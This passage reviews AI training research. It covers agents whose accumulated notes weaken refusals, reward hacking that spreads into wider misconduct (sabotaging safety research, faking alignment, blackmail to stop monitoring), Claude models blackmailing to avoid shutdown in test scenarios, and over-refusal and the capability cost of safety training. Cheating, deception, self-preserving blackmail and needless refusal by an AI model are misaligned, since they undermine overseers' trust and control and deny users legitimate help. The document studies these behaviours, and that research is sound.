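Shao and colleagues also found large changes in agents whose weights stayed fixed. They had a coding agent, built on the post-trained model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. For the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

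The model cannot have forgotten its safety training here, because its weights did not change, and deleting the notes would restore the old behaviour. Adding a line to the prompt telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

In another test, the notes recorded customers' ratings of a simulated service agent. The agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun offering refunds that nobody needed. Its behaviour changed abruptly because of one highly rated refund, whereas the decline in the Absolute Zero runs was slow.

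Selection can reduce safety even without notes. An automatic search for the best way to organise a coding agent produced a design that writes three solutions, then combines them or chooses among them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, all three refuse about 4.8% of the time. The whole fall is therefore about what one would expect if the final step discards refusals whenever at least one attempt contains a solution.

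Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to cause such changes. Seven models built up notes from ordinary web or household tasks, then received harmful requests. On all three safety tests, every model carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them.

Long prompts can themselves disrupt a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that each model carried out.

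| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. The notes describe how to complete tasks and contain almost nothing about when to stop, so adding more of them made the agents more inclined to act. But part of the increase came from the agents becoming more competent. The researchers read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that in some of them the agent had been failing at the harmful task only because it didn't know the required output format, which it then learned from the notes. This accounted for up to 17% of cases on the web tasks and 18% to 39% on the household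 tasks.

When the notes also recorded refusals of harmful requests, the agents became safer, but they completed fewer ordinary tasks because they refused too often. Notes on harmful tasks that an agent had carried out made the agents less safe.

### Misconduct learned from cheating

A verifier that accepts cheating adds a different danger, because it rewards bad behaviour directly. A model trained this way would be expected to cheat on similar tasks, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the bad behaviour can spread much further. They used RL on coding tasks whose tests a model could fool. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to be aligned.

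This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. One interpretation is that the training teaches a model what sort of character it is playing, and a character who deceives users about code would probably do other bad things.

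Inoculation prompting, the remedy that worked most reliably for MacDiarmid and colleagues, follows from this idea. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is a bad character, and the wider misconduct mostly does not appear. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

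Jose and Stastny reproduced the problem and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and described possible cheats in the prompt. After 24 updates, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also scored worse on safety evaluations, including whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Correcting the coding tests also prevented the problem. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

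Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model before RL began by training it on about 56,000 generated documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model appeared to believe the documents and defended their view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined score, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprepared models. This suggests that the views a model expresses before training are a poor guide to how later training will change it.

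Other remedies can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code in training. With the same prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers left the same kind of hidden misalignment.

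Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in RL, or on examples that included reasoning. These experiments used SFT, so they did not measure the effect after a full RL run. Anthropic adds that repeated passes over the same data sometimes weakened the inoculation. It also cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that inoculation blocked subliminal learning.

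### Whether good traits carry over

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it may spread good behaviour too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where engineers planned to shut them down.

They first had Claude write responses to about 10,000 similar scenarios and kept those in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Next, they added a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning while Claude wrote the responses, and removed it before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. Subliminal learning experiments use nearly the same procedure, in which a prompt gives the teacher a trait and the student never sees the prompt, but here the trait was plainly visible in the text.

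Training on 3 million tokens of a very different kind of data, conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced misconduct to roughly 1%. Reaching that rate with scenarios resembling the test took 85 million tokens. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader assessment. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the starting level. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

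These improvements lasted through later RL and grew, but that RL used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it did not test whether good traits survive long training on mathematics or code. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment research also did not test whether its gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks. Jose and Stastny cite a less encouraging result by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of alignment training between base training and post-training often did not survive the training that followed. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

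### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in design.

| Experiment | Each round starts from | What the process favours | Safety examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, SFT | Original model | Nothing in particular | None | Traits mostly steady or fading |
| Seven traits, restarted DPO | Original model | Latest model's answers | None | Traits mostly steady or fading |
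| Seven traits, continual DPO | Latest model | Latest model's answers | None | Some traits grew reliably |
| Absolute Zero | Latest model | Correct answers about programs | None | Gradual loss of safety |
| Notes from harmless tasks | Fixed weights, growing notes | Completing tasks | None | More harmful requests carried out |
| RL with faulty tests | Latest model | Cheating | None | Wider misconduct |
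| RL after constitution training | Latest model | Harmless behaviour | Throughout | Good traits persisted |

Only the DPO experiments varied the starting point while keeping the preference the same, so they are the best evidence that restarting prevents build-up. Continuing from the latest model lets changes accumulate, but what the process favours determines whether they make the model more or less safe. The Claude models in the last row also continued from the latest model, and they became safer.

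A reward for correct answers does nothing to reinforce refusals, because refusing a programming task never earns a point and the model should not refuse any of the tasks. The notes have the same bias towards acting, which would explain why safety declined in both kinds of experiment even though one of them did not change the weights.

The evidence on safety examples is weaker, because no experiment in the table added or removed them while holding everything else fixed. Including refusals in an agent's notes did help, but it also led to more unnecessary refusals. Safety training after an Absolute Zero run did little to repair the model's safety. A direct test would run Absolute Zero twice from a post-trained model, once with harmful requests mixed into every batch and a reward for refusing them, and once without.

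Restarting from the original model each round is practical for some loops. STaR did this and still improved. Restarting is much harder in RL, where a single run can make thousands of small updates, each building on the last, so developers have to rely more on what they reward and on keeping safety tasks in the training mix.

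## Before-and-after tests of whether alignment training costs capability

Keeping safety tasks in the training mix could reduce a model's capability if learning to refuse some requests makes it worse at handling others. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, but they use the term for quite different effects. Alignment training may damage an ability stored in the weights, so that the model fails problems it used to solve. The model may keep the ability but refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which is called over-refusal. A developer may also restrict the finished product without changing the weights, for example by blocking certain questions.

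### Measuring the costs

The usual measure of lost ability is

tax = test score before alignment training − test score after it

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and counting the refusals. Measuring how much the limits on a product reduce what it can do requires giving the same requests to the product and to the unrestricted model, which usually only the developer can do. These measures don't capture a loss of variety or human-likeness.

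The measured tax depends on which model counts as "before". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the base model, but a base model and its assistant version differ in much more than safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used Olmo 3's SFT data, in which about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations (7%) concern safety. If the other 93% raised a test score by five points and the safety examples lowered it by three, a comparison with the base model would show a two-point gain and no tax. A base model's score also depends heavily on how the tester presents the question.

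To measure how safety training affects capability, it is better to make it a separate stage and test the model before and after, or to train two models that differ only in their safety data. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that usefulness must fall. If only safety were measured, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

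### From a prompt to GPT-4

The first study of the tax was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. They compared models' scores with and without a prompt meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. On Python programming tasks, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights did noticeably better. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

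OpenAI then found losses from training. Its InstructGPT models went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a preference model trained on people's ratings. They became worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French. OpenAI's remedy was to mix text from base training into the RL stage, so that training maximised

average score − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of ordinary text

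*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that γ sets the strength of the term added to repair the capability losses. The term repaired most of them. OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), calls RLHF a low-tax technique and warns that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. Lin and colleagues later compared several other remedies. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), merging models worked best but still left a slight capability loss.

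Here too, the effect seemed to depend on model size. In a 2022 paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion weights. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives an average exam score of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. But the average gap between the model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy grew from about one percentage point before post-training to about seven afterwards.

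These early comparisons cover whole stages of post-training, so they provide little evidence about safety training in particular. Post-training has also changed a great deal. InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 human-written example answers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and modern systems often use millions of examples.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning lost much more capability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a post-trained Qwen model on worked reasoning. The study then ran SFT for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two sets of safe responses. DirectRefusal responses all had the same short thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses contained long reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family.

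| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. It may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, in which case the loss has little to do with safety. Training another copy on equally short answers about harmless subjects would test that. The loss from SafeChain is also less certain than it looks, because almost half of it comes from the model getting three fewer questions right on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30.

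Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the loss in capability differed widely between two other models in their paper. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lost only one point on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, after SafeChain, though its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

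### Safety data in the model's own words

Tiansheng Huang, who led that study, also worked on a remedy. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on another model's writing. Before training a model, they had it rephrase each safety example in its own words. If the new version was too long, or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original.

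There is a simple reason why this could help. For each token of an example, SFT pushes up that token's score in proportion to

1 − the model's current probability for the token

A token to which the model assigned 80% probability gets a training push of 0.2, and one to which it assigned 1% gets a push of 0.99. When another writer produced the text, many of the large pushes concern phrasing unrelated to safety, yet they change weights also used for mathematics. When the text is in the model's own wording, more of the change affects whether the model refuses. Singh and colleagues' finding that PaLM 2 learned more from its own solutions than from human ones also fits this explanation.

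The researchers tested the idea on s1.1-7B, with all the weights open to change. Its average reasoning score was 57.8% before safety training.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

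Rewording recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal but little of it with STAR-1. On a 32-billion-weight version of the model, DirectRefusal lowered the score from 68.4% to 47.0%, but only to 60.1% after rewording.

Xie and colleagues also found that models whose mathematics answers had drifted further from their old ones had lost more accuracy. That correlation is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that has stopped reasoning will write different answers anyway. The rewording experiment is stronger evidence, although the model may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's very short thoughts, which could explain part of the benefit. The absolute scores also warrant some caution, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH-500 in the same test, while its makers had reported about 75% on problems of this kind. Some of the apparent reasoning loss could therefore come from problems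 with answer formats or the 5,000-token limit.

In one run, the researchers trained a small LoRA add-on on the reworded DirectRefusal data. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7% with no loss in reasoning, where the score went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The original wording had no effect on safety with the same LoRA settings, so this run cannot show how much of the protection of reasoning came from the rewording and how much from the gentler update.

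### Rewards for safe reasoning

RL avoids training a model on wording unlike its own, because the model learns from responses it wrote itself. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's responses to harmful requests for assessing the risk in the reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful safe advice in the answer. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o checks the responses using written guidance for each prompt, which is a weaker check than an answer key.

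The training mixed these requests with mathematics, code and general questions. At each step, the method computes an update s that would improve safety and an update r that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, it replaces s with

s − (s · r ÷ r · r) × r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). The safety update s would move the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning. The formula changes s to (0, 2), which leaves the first weight unchanged and keeps the update to the second. This protects reasoning only for very small steps, and only to the extent that the sampled problems represent reasoning in general.

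Sun and colleagues applied the method to three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The capability score averages five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Weights | Safety before | Safety after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

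The averages barely moved, although the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two programming tests. Ordinary GRPO with a single reward for safety lowered scores by 0.9 to 3.8 points, so even plain RL did much less damage than SFT on DirectRefusal did in the other experiments. The correction for conflicting updates made only a small difference. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 90.6% to 93.1% on MATH-500 and from 32.5% to 33.7% on the programming test where it had fallen.

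They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Harmless requests refused

Capability tests contain almost no prompts that a model is likely to refuse, so they don't detect over-refusal. Sun and colleagues measured it separately for the 7-billion-parameter model, using three collections of harmless prompts, many of which look like harmful ones.

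| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| R1-ACT | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.0% |

The version of SAVeR² that kept its capability scores refused nearly half of these harmless prompts. When the training data also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, with a reward for answering them, refusals fell by more than half and the safety score fell by three points. These refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where few requests look dangerous.

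Xie and colleagues found it very easy to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but hard to do so without making it refuse harmless ones too. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, but reduced the share of harmless questions it answered in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, from 100% to 51.8%. That share was 81.2% after training on the full R1-ACT data, which includes requests that the model should judge harmless and answer, and 43.8% after training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful.

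### Alignment material in base training

Safety training after pretraining has to change habits a model already has. Tice and colleagues tried to shape those habits earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on web text, adding about 1% generated documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then described such choices to the models and offered a good and a bad action. The base model trained without the extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with them. On questions about situations the generated documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

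All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, so comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of the alignment material than comparing a base model with an assistant would. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%. Average accuracy on seven capability tests was 49% without the documents, 45% with them throughout base training, and 47% when the researchers added them only near the end.

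Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax. A drop of four points out of 49 is not trivial, but alignment training may not have caused it, because they could do only one run of each kind and the order of the data also changed. Most of the drop came from two tests of simple science and everyday physical reasoning. They also did not test whether the benefit survives long RL, and choosing between two described actions is a much easier test than behaving well while carrying out a task.

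### The same preferences, different costs

The cost of a fixed alignment procedure also varies between models. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a control for the strength of alignment. They gave a chat model an extra layer and trained only that layer with DPO, on answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The combined model scores each possible next token as

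λ × score with the new layer + (1 − λ) × score without it

At λ = 0 the preference training has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and at 2 the formula exaggerates it.

| Test | Model | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2% | 72.7% | 65.5% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
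| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 58.4% | 61.1% |

At normal strength, the same preference data raised Llama's arithmetic score by nearly four points and lowered Qwen's by more than nine. Qwen's score had more room to fall, since it started 25 points higher. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

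The training method also mattered. With the extra layer at normal strength, Qwen's rating for its second reply in a conversation fell from 7.01 to 6.70 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues call this an alignment tax and attribute it to preference data that contain only single exchanges. But ordinary DPO, which trained all the weights on the same data, raised the rating to 7.80.

### When reasoning training weakens refusals

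Even a single stage of capability training can make a model less safe. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%, depending on the training data.

Part of the effect may come from reasoning at length rather than from any change in the weights. Qwen3 models can run with written reasoning on or off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes using the same weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and from 16.4% to 18.9% for the one with 4 billion. At 8 billion, the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% could be due to chance. When they also counted unsafe material in the reasoning itself, the rate rose at every size.

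However, reasoning does not have to make a model less safe. On one benchmark, Olmo 3's reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of prompts, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary assistant and 39.0% for the base model they share. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models. It found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were less safe than the models they came from, but that the three safest models were all reasoning models.

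Latif and colleagues also made VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong mathematical reasoning, safer with little compute. They repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and moved the weights towards the better copies while keeping them near their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the same rate as the Qwen model from which VibeThinker descends. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. They have not yet tested for over-refusal, and they trained only one model once.

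### Sending requests to a weaker model

A developer can also restrict a capable model without training capabilities out of it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This routing doesn't change the stronger model's weights, but users whose requests go to the weaker model get worse answers.

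A safeguard can reduce average performance only slightly while affecting a few users much more. Suppose it diverts 4% of requests to a weaker model, which succeeds on 60% of them, where the stronger model would have succeeded on 80%. The overall success rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points, but for a security researcher whose every question triggers the safeguard, it falls by 20. A capability test run without the safeguard would not detect either drop.

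### A necessary trade-off?

Similar gains in safety came with very different losses in capability across these experiments. Training on STAR-1 lowered capability by four points in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and by 17 in Xie and colleagues' model, although the two groups used different tests and training settings. LIMO-32B lost capability without becoming safer, while the LoRA run made a model much safer with no measurable loss. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from particular methods, especially SFT on a narrow set of short or unfamiliar responses. Even good methods may cause a small loss, since differences of a point or two are hard to distinguish from noise and no set of tests covers every skill.

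Over-refusal is harder to eliminate. A toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same question, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. Better judgement can reduce mistaken refusals of harmless requests, as the harmless examples in SAVeR² did, but some requests will stay ambiguous, and developers will have to choose between helping some people who mean harm and refusing some who don't.

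Experiments on small open models are more useful for identifying which methods reduce capability than for estimating how much the leading models lose. Most of these experiments added brief safety training to a finished model with at most 32 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 for harmlessness and reasoning together in its final RL stage. The early studies also found smaller losses, or gains, in larger models. Latif and colleagues' audit is further evidence against a strict trade-off between safety and capability across models. Three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful prompts, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights did so for more than half. The commercial services' lower rates may be partly due to filters outside the model.

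Only the developers of a leading model can properly measure how much capability it loses to safety training. They would have to train it with and without the safety data and publish both sets of scores, including how often each version refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4 came fairly close, but it is more than three years old and did not separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of RLHF.

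## Comparisons with human behaviour and human writing

Capability tests measure whether answers are correct, so they miss changes in how closely a model resembles people. Researchers have looked for such changes in three properties: how well a model predicts what people do, how closely its prose matches human prose, and how varied its answers are when someone asks the same question many times. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. For example, when people choose a "random" number from 1 to 10, they pick 7 far more than a tenth of the time. A model that spreads its picks evenly is more varied than people but predicts their choices less accurately.

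### Predicting what people do

A collection called Psych-201 holds transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used it to compare base models with their post-trained versions in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In one experiment, people press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another if it is not, as with "bunkpunk". The model reads the transcript up to each keypress, and its score is the average of

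−log(probability the model gave to the person's actual response)

Lower scores are better. An actual response scores 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if the model assigned it 10%. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, the same as if it had assigned every actual response a probability of 21%.

Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the decline with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average decline was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

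These effects are small, since by a common convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores followed bell curves, a random score from the base model would be better than a random score from the instruction-tuned one only about 53% of the time. But d divides the difference by the spread of the scores, which is wider because some human responses are much harder to predict than others. A loss can therefore look small on this measure and still appear in nearly every comparison.

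The gap has grown in Qwen, the one model family that the researchers followed over time. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

Post-trained models may predict people's choices less well partly because they are less random than people, but post-training also changed which response they considered most likely. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A 60% scores 0.67, while one that gives A 90% scores 0.98, which is worse. Both models rank A first, so lower randomness alone would not change the share of responses that match the model's top choice. Binz and colleagues found that this share fell in experiments with a fixed set of options.

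The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. In reasoning, training for correct answers moves a model away from the wrong answers that people commonly give. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly helped, changing the scores by between −0.02 and 0.02.

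Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the collection, predicted people better by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on tasks absent from its training data. This suggests that the problem is the goal of ordinary post-training, rather than changing a base model's weights. Some of Centaur's gain may come from familiarity with the transcript format, and the result doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good predictor of people.

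### Games with a history

Post-training improves the prediction of human decisions in some situations, but base models usually predicted better in a study of games that last several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in these games. The base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with the decisions in 213 of the 235 comparisons with usable predictions.

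Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people play only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. The reversal also appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what people approve of from what they do. When a game is played once, people's choices correlate fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with that solution (0.41) than the base models' did (0.28). Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and bluff, and the equilibrium predicts their choices poorly. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse in both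 kinds of game.

The prompt doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage. They still won about five to one whether both models received the same plain text or the format meant for the assistant. When the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons to 3. However, the human players in these games faced language models, usually without knowing it.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made models worse at predicting human behaviour in every area, including risky choices. The scoring may explain part of this. A correlation can be high if a model ranks the lotteries correctly, even if all its probabilities are too extreme, while the score Binz and colleagues used penalises overconfidence. Many Psych-201 transcripts also include a long run of the same person's earlier choices, which makes them more like the later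 rounds of a game.

### Where variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights to find out when in training a model's answers become alike. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks from arithmetic to story writing. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the lists.

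The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL directly on the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model's SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the assistant's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data determines when diversity disappears. However, the comparison doesn't isolate breadth. The assistant's SFT started from the reasoning model after that model's SFT, so the broader data had restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed. The two data sets also differed in format and content.

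The 93% figure for direct RL needs similar caution, because RL may have preserved variety largely by changing the models so little. These models answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. When the ordinary assistant went through RL, its diversity on GSM8K fell by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss from any single stage other than SFT. Rewarding correct answers can evidently reduce a model's diversity substantially on the tasks the reward covers.

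Turning off the written reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 32% but did not restore the variety. The narrowing is therefore in the weights and not just an effect of reasoning before answering.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a model answers the same sum sixteen times, getting it right eight times and making a different mistake each of the other eight, removing the mistakes makes its answers more alike. To separate this effect from a loss of variety that removing mistakes doesn't explain, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers, on six tasks with checkable results.

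The share of the lost variety that was among correct answers differed widely by task. It was 83% on instructions with strict format rules and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two programming tests, it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety lost on those tests had consisted of incorrect answers.

The narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. Majority voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model had less room to improve, but its attempts were also so similar that extra ones added little. This is related to how base models catch up with RL-trained ones over many attempts.

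Stories have no correct answer, and variety is part of what people want from them. Both finished models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the diversity of their stories fell by 63%. By another measure, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished models' to about 2.6. The reasoning model's stories used a more varied vocabulary, so a count of different words would have missed the loss. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared stories in pairs, and a human reader who saw all 16 might have been less impressed by the finished models.

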